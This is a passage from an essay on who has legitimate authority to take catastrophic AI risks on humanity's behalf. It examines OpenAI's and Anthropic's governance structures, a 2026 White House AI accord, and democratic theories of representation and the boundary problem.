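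Bostrom does not claim that his calculations authorize anybody, and writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". His surgery comparison supports the same conclusion, since heart patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, and a surgeon could not operate on a whole ward just because the average patient stood to gain.

### The member for Bristol

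Executives might stop appealing to consent and instead claim to be trustees, who decide by their own judgment but must serve other people's interests. Trustees do not need permission for each decision, so no single objector can veto what they do.

Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of this independence in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774, after winning a seat in Parliament. His fellow member had told the voters that their instructions should bind him. Burke promised to give their wishes great weight, but told them, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He argued that government was a matter of reason, and that it made no sense for people three hundred miles from the debate to settle a question before anyone had discussed it.

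An AI executive could say much the same about a public that has not seen the latest test results. But Burke was speaking to Bristol voters who had just had the chance to choose someone else. He described his judgment as a trust from Providence, but he owed his seat to those voters, and he accepted a duty to put their interests before his own in all cases.

Bristol's voters could also remove Burke as their member. According to the editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke later defied his constituents' wishes and may well have been right to. By 1780 they were so discontented that he had no hope of winning. He withdrew, but stayed in Parliament by accepting a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

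Burke's career illustrates three parts of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes authorization as how representatives get their position, and accountability as people's ability to punish them or make them respond. The third part, substantive representation, is acting for others by advancing their interests. An elected member may neglect voters whom an unelected campaigner serves well. An AI executive could therefore act admirably for humanity without being authorized by it or accountable to it.

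The political scientist Jane Mansbridge puts less emphasis on punishment. If people choose a representative who already wants what they want, they can monitor the representative less and rely more on explanations of decisions. Her approach works only if the people whom the representative serves do the choosing, and it still keeps some sanctions. An executive like Amodei therefore doesn't meet its conditions just by publishing long essays about his reasoning.

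A guardian may be a better model for AI executives than a member of Parliament, because a child does not choose a guardian.

| | Member of Parliament | Child's guardian | AI executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Voters in a constituency | Usually a court, or a parent by will | Founders, shareholders or a board |
| Whom they must serve | Constituents and the nation | The child | Mainly the company |
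| Conflicts of interest | Must declare outside interests | A court can block self-dealing | Often owns part of the company |
| Who can remove them | Voters, at the next election | A court | Usually the board |

Some scholars think a state's authority rests on a duty like a guardian's, a view Rost attributes to the legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent. On this view, people need not have chosen whoever governs them, but the governor must act in their interest and they must be able to revoke the arrangement. A conscientious executive might act in the public's interest, but the public would still need a law or an institution outside the executive's control to dismiss the executive. Company charters can add duties toward the public, but someone must be able to enforce them.

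Courts also appoint guardians for people who cannot manage their own affairs, but most of the people whom AI puts at risk are competent adults. The comparison with guardianship suits children and future generations better, but a court would hardly appoint a guardian who stood to make a fortune by risking the child's life.

### The careful steward

One defense of the current AI leaders relies on neither hypothetical consent nor a formal appointment. It holds that several companies can build powerful AI, so someone probably will, and it is better if that someone is careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic was founded on a theory of this kind. He argues that the danger depends heavily on how developers build AI, and that a careful developer can make the overall risk lower than it would be if that developer did not exist.

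Part of the effect is supposed to come from rivals copying good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the policy after a few candidates do this.

Suppose a careless company would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careful one 4%. If one or the other is certain to build the system, everyone has a strong reason to prefer the careful one. The careful company's founders might reasonably feel that staying out of the business would be irresponsible.

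The comparison depends on the assumption that the careless company would have built the same system just as soon anyway. Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works better if Anthropic leads, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. A careful company that drew careless ones into a faster race could raise the total risk. Leaders of every company can also believe that theirs is the careful one. In *AI 2027*, the leaders of OpenBrain and DeepCent could presumably each cite the other company as the reason to continue.

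Suppose, however, that Anthropic is the safest company and that the race would be just as fast without it. The public would then have good reason to be glad that Anthropic exists. But if two strangers were fighting over the wheel of your taxi, wanting the better driver to win would not mean you had hired either of them. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better than other people is enough to put someone in charge of them.

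Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers one possible argument that people who would decide better have a right to decide. On Raz's account, authorities are legitimate if following their directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not have chosen the authority or understand its reasoning. But Rost notes that Raz limits this to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance for themselves. The public can form some opinion of Anthropic from the models it has released, but not of how the company would handle a system that could kill everyone. To have authority on Raz's account, Anthropic's leaders would also need to decide better than the other available deciders, who might include a competent regulator and not just a reckless rival.

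The steward argument may still justify a temporary role. If a bus driver faints, a passenger who can drive may take the wheel and steer to the kerb, but has no right to finish the route. Similarly, if power would otherwise go to a reckless company, a careful one might be justified in holding it while trying to transfer the decisions to someone with a better claim to make them.

Amodei is doing some of this by proposing laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. But he has also concluded, on everyone's behalf, that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". On those terms, the public cannot end the company's stewardship unless the company changes its mind.

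## Company charters and benefit trusts as sources of authority

An AI company can partly answer the complaint that its leaders are self-appointed stewards by giving someone else the power to stop the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both commit to benefiting humanity in their founding documents, and both have set up bodies that can replace some or all of their directors. If these arrangements work, executives have to serve humanity even when they would prefer not to.

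Suppose, though, that your neighbours form an association to manage your garden. Its rules require members to act only for your benefit, and an independent committee can expel anyone who digs up a flower bed for profit. The rules are good, but you never asked anyone to manage your garden, and your neighbours can't gain the right to do it by making promises to one another.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

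OpenAI declared in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the strict duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

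A client can sue a disloyal lawyer, but OpenAI's Charter is a statement of principles and gives humanity no right to sue. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was close enough to building AGI, and careful enough, to deserve its help.

The Charter had some force because a nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. Other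 reports gave safety as part of the reason.

Whatever its motive, OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not enforce its decision. Although the employees had no vote, OpenAI would have been worth little without them. A board that cannot replace one executive would presumably also struggle to stop a model on which the staff's fortunes depended.

*Harvard Law: Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper in which the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's old board with the one at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold Ben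 & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 to $26 billion over the next few months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed and the directors who cared most about safety left. He assumes the board acted for the sake of safety, which the independent review disputes. Two failures are a small sample, and a board that explained itself better might have won.

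In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI also agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

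These are serious powers, but the people who hold them are close to the business. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene against him to stop a release. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". One exception is the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who became a Foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

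Fried has the opposite worry, that nothing stops the Foundation's directors from harming investors the way the 2023 board did. He doubts that the present directors, whom he says Altman selected, will do "anything crazy", but thinks their successors might. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure hindered a stock market listing.

### Who can sue

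OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's specific purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

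The law does not say how much weight directors should give each of these. Directors who believed a new model carried a 1% risk of catastrophe could weigh that against the profits and medical benefits, and release it. A court would generally accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and had not done something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Directors can meet that standard and still take risks that most of the public would refuse.

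Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must together own either 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) charged in its public offering, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A hedge fund could quickly buy enough to qualify, while people who owned no shares could not sue, however many of them there were. Under the Delaware statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. The company must report at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but that report also goes to stockholders.

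An ordinary trust gives its beneficiaries much stronger rights. Suppose a grandmother leaves $100,000 in trust for her two grandchildren, and the trustee puts the money into his brother's failing restaurant. Without having to buy anything first, the grandchildren can demand to see the accounts, sue to recover the money, and ask a court to remove the trustee.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people. Its aim includes humanity's long-term benefit, but that does not make every person a beneficiary in the way that grandchildren can be beneficiaries of a family trust.

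### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nobody outside the company and the Trust had a say in choosing the trustees, however good they may be.

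The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against it or replace the directors they elected with people more likely to stop it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions, but it would presumably have to do so through the board. Working through the board may not be enough either. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to leave such a decision to the board.

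The Trust also has to use its powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that one of the Trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three Trust directors and three others, including Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie. For several months, Amodei and the other two could therefore have outvoted the Trust's directors, although the Trust was supposed to control the board and act as a check on him.

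| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Financial stake in the company | 26% of the shares | None |
| Power over a model's release | Its safety committee can halt it | Only through the directors it appoints |

Stockholders can also change the Trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote, describes three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained its majority on the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route "a kind of failsafe", and the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

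Fried considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because of the failsafe. Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will not go too far, so investors have less reason to fear them and the arrangement is more likely to last. This restraint is only partly good for the public, which would most need the trustees to go further than investors would like when a model was both extremely profitable and extremely dangerous.

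Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed who can overrule the trustees. Its seven founders now control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Ordinary investors bought more than a billion shares in the offering, but even together they could not outvote the founders on those matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust was supposed to be a check on these same people, some of whom run the company. The founders' share has no economic value of its own, but founders and employees typically own other stock in the company.

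The founders' control protects Anthropic from investors who want it to cut corners, but that control can lapse. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the public shareholders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists. This would make it harder to take over the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company at that point, though he thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

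### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known safety commitment in a policy rather than its charter. In 2023 it promised to pause developing more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026 it dropped its promise of a unilateral pause and adopted more flexible plans. SaferAI, which grades AI companies' safety practices, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, putting it in the "weak" category with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

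The case for the change is again the careful steward's argument that if a careful company stops alone, its careless rivals will carry on and the world may end up with more dangerous AI. That could well be true, but it was just as true in 2023. The promise was valuable because it would have applied even when pausing was expensive, and a promise to pause only when rivals do commits the company to much less.

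No one outside Anthropic had to agree to the change either. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Trust. Delaware law did not prevent this, since directors who must balance profit and safety may conclude that a unilateral pause would serve neither. The people whom a pause would have protected could not enforce Anthropic's promise.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives little sign that the promise will return. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators but will not slow down on its own.

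Amodei gave a more favourable account of Anthropic's strategy in his November 2026 essay. He wrote that leading by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top", does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also said that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. If so, that is real evidence of restraint, but Anthropic itself decided whether to exercise it and how much.

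### What the signers can give away

Defenders of these structures can reasonably point to the limits on directors of ordinary companies. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, who had tried to protect its community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not pursue such a mission at the expense of its value to stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation have much more freedom. If Anthropic's board refused to release a lucrative model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, a shareholder who sued would have a hard time winning.

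The structures also reduce the conflict of interest that made the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* troubling. Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, and they choose most of its directors. Few companies have gone even this far. Gioino notes that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati set up a body of this kind when they left OpenAI to found their own AI companies. The public should probably prefer Anthropic with its Trust to Anthropic without it.

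How much the public should prefer the Trust depends on what happens when safety becomes expensive. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. The public has an even greater interest in the answer, which nobody will know until Anthropic misses a target.

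A company can be admirably restrained and still lack the right to endanger people. A grandmother can put $100,000 in trust because the money is hers. Anthropic's founders could likewise give the trustees power over the board because the company was theirs to organize, but they never had authority over the safety of people in Lagos or Lima, so they could not pass it on. Similarly, two people can sign a contract that promises you a present, but they cannot sign away your right to object when they put you in danger.

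A charity can offer soup to people who never signed its charter, and it doesn't need the town's permission because people can decline the soup. But its charter would not justify adding an experimental drug to the water supply for everyone's benefit, however sincerely its trustees cared about public health.

Amodei says that AI needs "legitimate democratic processes", but the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that such a process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say in their use. In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could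 abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then said he was not sure about "handing over" the technology, and spoke of oversight or joint governance that would take years to arrange.

Amodei's worry about a single government is reasonable. But Anthropic keeps the power until the right combination exists, and Amodei would have a large part in judging which combination is right.

A company cannot easily meet Lovely's demand for a public decision, but it could do more to let outsiders challenge it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, observe that nearly everyone wants AI to serve the public interest but few agree on what that requires. They therefore think the public needs ways to contest companies' decisions as well as to offer advice, which companies can ignore. To contest decisions, people need the ability to organize, a separation of powers,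 and information from outside the company.

The Trust falls well short of these standards. It divides power inside Anthropic, but members of the public cannot elect a trustee or sue one for neglecting humanity. As of early October, according to loops, they also could not read the agreement that governs the Trust. Anthropic could change some of this, for example by letting a court or a legislature appoint some of the trustees, or by letting a public official enforce their duties.

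OpenAI has already moved slightly in this direction, because California's attorney general can hold it to the agreement it made in 2025. The attorney general is elected and so has a claim to act for the public that OpenAI's directors lack, but that claim covers only California's voters.

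## Elected governments and the people they do not represent

American voters can remove a president's party from the White House, so a president has a better answer to "Who elected you?" than Dario Amodei could give. If the problem with AI executives is that nobody elected them, the natural remedy is to move the biggest decisions to elected officials.

How well the remedy works depends on what authority voters give the officials they elect. It also depends on who can vote, because a critical choice about AI puts at risk billions of people who cannot vote in the country that makes it.

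### What voters hand over

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the disagreement among people who share a society about how to run it. Even well-meaning people's judgment leans toward their own interests and experience. If one group imposes its view, it treats everyone else's judgment as worth less. Christiano argues that giving each person an equal say is the way to settle disputes that visibly treats everyone as an equal. Someone who ignores a democratic law because they think they know better puts themselves above their fellow citizens. The losers of a fair election therefore have a reason to accept the winners' decisions even when the winners are wrong, but they have no such reason to accept an AI company's decisions.

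In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), Allen Buchanan argues that a government can be justified in making and enforcing laws without everyone's consent, which no government has ever had. It must do a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of the people it rules, and respect those rights while doing so. Where democratic institutions are possible, it must also be democratic, because otherwise a few people hold power over others who are morally their equals. On his account, winning an election is not enough. A president who won fairly but then let a company take a serious risk of killing the whole population, for little benefit, would be failing to protect people's most basic right, their right to life.

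Voters can authorize decisions that they never thought about. Nobody chose a president in 2016 for his views on coronaviruses, yet few people conclude that the government had no right to respond to one in 2020. So the fact that an AI decision was never an election issue does not by itself make it illegitimate. AI policy was also an election issue to some extent in 2024. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation, so Republican voters who read that promise knew they were voting for lighter regulation.

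Still, a vote for a candidate is weak evidence of the voter's view on any single issue. A party can win an election even if most voters oppose its position on each issue, taken separately. Suppose there are five voters, two parties and three issues, one of which is AI. Three voters each agree with the Blue party on two issues and with the Red party on one, and that one issue is different for each of them. The other two voters agree with Red on all three. If everyone votes for the party they agree with more often, Blue wins 3–2. Yet only two of the five voters agree with Blue about AI, and the same is true of each of the other issues. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox.

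Christiano argues that voters should choose their society's aims and can leave the means to officials and experts. The means include which agency should test a model, and for how long. But a society could hardly have a more basic aim to settle than how large a chance of extinction to accept in return for cures and faster growth, so officials who treat this as a technical detail are answering a question that belongs to the voters.

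Elected officials who let a company risk the electorate's existence by developing AI may also be ending voters' ability to decide anything else. A president would need no vote from anybody to allow this, whereas giving every eighteen-year-old American the vote in 1971 took a constitutional amendment, approved by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a legislature cannot transfer its power to someone else, because the people gave it authority "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". Officials who put a superintelligence beyond human control would be making a permanent legislator. Under Christiano's theory, a majority similarly has no authority to strip a minority of its equal say, because the majority's own authority comes from that equality. A majority could not justify an AI takeover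 by saying that it would treat all citizens alike, because they would be equal only to one another and none of them would have a say in what ruled them.

An election gives officials fairly wide authority to regulate AI, including by making rules that experts dislike. It is much harder to interpret an election as permission to risk the electorate's survival, particularly if nobody put that choice to the voters.

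### A lunch at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that Austin criticized for bypassing any statute or public vote, is a good test of how much an elected official adds. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the seven people who signed it on 29 September 2026. President Trump was the only one voters had elected. The others were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for his company xAI.

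The companies agreed to four layers of controls. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment, and makes sure they do not hack into other people's systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

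These measures are sensible and would make a company that followed them safer. But the accord is not a law, and according to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the signers' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Under the four layers, each company still decides whether to train or release a model. The final check is a committee of its own board, much like the bodies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

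So the President left the decisions with the executives and endorsed that arrangement. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei also signed the accord, but told reporters that it was only "a start".

The public had less say in the accord, which Trump compared to a constitution, than in the American Constitution. Before the Constitution took effect, nine of the thirteen states had to ratify it at conventions whose members the voters had chosen. The accord came out of a closed-door lunch with technology executives, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports, and the public learned its contents when Trump posted it online.

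Congress had almost no part in it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, joined Trump and the executives when they spoke to reporters on the White House driveway. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) sums up his contribution in its headlines as a pledge of "steady hands" and no legislation. Some House Democrats had wanted Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will one day become law, and several members of Congress had their own bills. Basu reports that Trump's request to Congress that day was to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in law.

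Leaving Congress out is a problem of representation as well as law. Slightly more than half of the Americans who voted in 2024 chose someone other than Trump, and they have an equal say mainly through the members of Congress they elected. A law would also apply to companies that were not at the lunch, and it would still apply to the six that were if one of them changed its mind.

Political donations also make it harder to claim that citizens have an equal say. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the President. This doesn't show that the gift bought anything. But citizens' reason to defer to elected officials depends on each citizen having had the same influence over who governs, and few can donate that much or meet the winner in person.

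Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Days later, he announced a group led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such appointments are routine, but an appointee's authority comes from the same American voters as the President's, so delegation gives no representation to people outside that electorate.

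### Who gets to be "the people"

In 2014 Scotland held a referendum on whether to leave the United Kingdom. Only people living in Scotland could vote, although independence would have changed the country for people living in England too. An earlier vote on who should take part would not have settled the question, because someone would first have had to decide who could vote in that one. A democracy therefore cannot use a vote to choose its first voters, which philosophers call the boundary problem.

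The best-known solution is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Robert Goodin defends it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), arguing that countries group people together only because their interests tend to be connected. Borders are a rough guide to whose interests are connected, and most were drawn for other reasons.

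Goodin then shows that the principle reaches much further than it seems to. Suppose the American government holds a vote on whether to switch on a system that might kill everyone. If the vote goes against the system, Indonesians carry on as before, so it seems they were unaffected and had no claim to take part. If the vote goes in favour, they had a claim all along. Nobody could tell who was entitled to vote until the votes were counted. To avoid this circularity, Goodin concludes that the principle must cover everyone any possible outcome might affect. Since voters could always have chosen something else, or put something else on the agenda, the principle then gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

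Many people take this conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. Robert Nozick had already offered a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

On the main rival view, only people who must obey a decision should have a say in it. Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that a democracy should include all adults subject to its laws, except visitors and people who cannot manage their own affairs. This fits ordinary practice fairly well. Canadians care a great deal about American interest rates but have no vote on them, and American law does not govern their lives.

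Dahl's view, however, gives strange results when applied to a lethal risk. Indonesians would have some claim to be heard if an American law made them fill in a form, but none if a decision in California killed them, because that decision would not require them to do anything. A better principle might fall between the two. Carol Gould suggests in *Globalizing Democracy and Human Rights* (2004) that outsiders deserve input into decisions that seriously affect their human rights. Her test would include the Indonesians but leave Nozick's suitors without a vote, because nobody has a right to marry a particular woman.

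Christiano is wary of giving everyone a vote on everything for a different reason. He thinks equal votes are fair when people have roughly equal stakes, and a country's citizens usually have far more at stake in its schools and taxes than foreigners do. That is a good reason to keep Indonesians out of American school board elections, but it doesn't justify ignoring them when the risk is extinction, because an Indonesian has as much life to lose as an American of the same age and health.

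Children fit neither principle well. They are subject to the law, and AI affects them as much as anyone, but no country lets young children vote. About three in ten people alive are under eighteen. We normally excuse their exclusion because it is temporary. A ten-year-old who dislikes the tax system can vote against it in eight years. But that excuse doesn't apply to a decision that might kill her before she turns eighteen.

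Future people are even harder to account for. Dahl's view leaves them out because they are not yet subject to anyone's laws. The all-affected principle seems to include them, but if a catastrophe prevents them from ever existing, it is hard to say whom it has affected. If everyone who might exist had a vote, the living would be so outnumbered that they would have practically no influence over their own lives. Some governments instead appoint a person to speak for future generations. Wales has had a commissioner for this since 2016, who can advise and criticize public bodies but cannot veto what they do.

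### Two governments and a fifth of humanity

The American President cannot speak for the world, but two powerful governments might come closer than one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, proposed such an arrangement in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Like the earlier work, it is a detailed scenario, but it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments" delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

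On rounded recent figures, the people who could be said to stand behind such a deal are as follows.

| Group | Number of people | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 | 77 million | 0.9% |
| Americans eligible to vote | 245 million | 3% |
| Everyone in the United States | 345 million | 4% |
| Everyone in the United States and China | 1.75 billion | 21% |
| Everyone | 8.3 billion | 100% |

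About 6.5 billion people live elsewhere. The 21% also overstates the share of people who have given either government authority, because Chinese citizens do not choose their national leaders in competitive elections. If we count only people who could vote for one of the two governments, the figure falls to 3%.

The American half of the plan has a stronger claim to consent than the accord does. In the scenario, presidential candidates keep facing questions about AI and "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", so voters would at least have a chance to choose between approaches. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that the simplest idea would win such a campaign, and that the government would take over the AI companies altogether. A takeover would give the decisions to elected officials, but it would do nothing for the 6.5 billion.

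Other governments could give consent for their own people. The scenario refers to limits on AI progress and robot production "negotiated by the governments of the world", which suggests that the deal includes more than two countries. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state that has not agreed to it, so other states would have to agree to be bound. The United States and China can restrain their own companies without anyone else's agreement, but stopping a data centre in Brazil without Brazil's agreement would mean using force.

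The two governments might instead justify the delay by its results. If it prevents extinction, it protects everyone's most basic right, as Buchanan requires, and it does so for Brazilians as well as Americans. In the scenario, the average person also becomes about 200 times richer over the 2030s, thanks partly to a "Citizen's Dividend". But the AI Futures Project wrote these results along with the plan, and two governments starting a real delay could only hope for them. During ten more years without superintelligence, many people might also die whom better medicine could have saved, most of them outside the two countries.

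Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane give a more usable test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An international body should do better than the feasible alternatives, avoid serious injustice and keep to its own stated aims. It also needs the continuing consent of democratic states and must give outsiders enough information to challenge it. If the alternative is a race, a US–China deal could easily be better. But outsiders would have trouble getting enough information to challenge the deal if the two governments treated everything about AI as a military secret.

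The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for a deal that two rivals made and others approved later. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the drafting, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Almost every country has since joined. Many of them still resent it because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the rest must forgo them, but they could have stayed out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did.

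Plan A could gain authority in the same way, by starting with two governments and asking everyone else to ratify it. A delay suits this approach because people would still be alive to object to it. Other countries' approval would mean little if refusing changed nothing, so those that joined later would need some power to amend or end the deal.

They would need that power most at the end of a delay, because a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 includes building it then. Two governments have a fairly strong case for stopping their own companies from endangering the world, even without consulting anyone, because people generally don't need permission to stop threatening their neighbours. It doesn't follow that the same governments may decide by themselves when the threat is small enough to resume, since by then they would have had ten years to consult others.

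For now, even the US and Chinese governments are not close to agreement on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the President rejected this within days of signing his accord, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. According to headlines in The Straits Times, developing countries were asking at the United Nations for a bigger say in the future of AI, and Singapore was proposing a UN convention on AI safety.

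### Governments as guardians of foreigners

Perhaps outsiders don't need a vote if somebody with power has a duty to look after them. Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent build a theory of international law on this idea in *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). The theory extends Fox-Decent's view that a state's relationship to its own people is somewhat like a guardian's to a child, adding duties to everyone else. International law divides the world among states and gives each one charge of its own territory. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that this division is acceptable to the people it shuts out only if each state holds its power partly on humanity's behalf. A state may control its border, for example, but it may not turn away a refugee without hearing why she has come.

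States already accept some duties like this toward people who cannot vote for them. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to let fumes from its territory cause serious harm in another. Canada had to pay compensation and the smelter had to limit its fumes, even though the American farmers had no vote in Canada.

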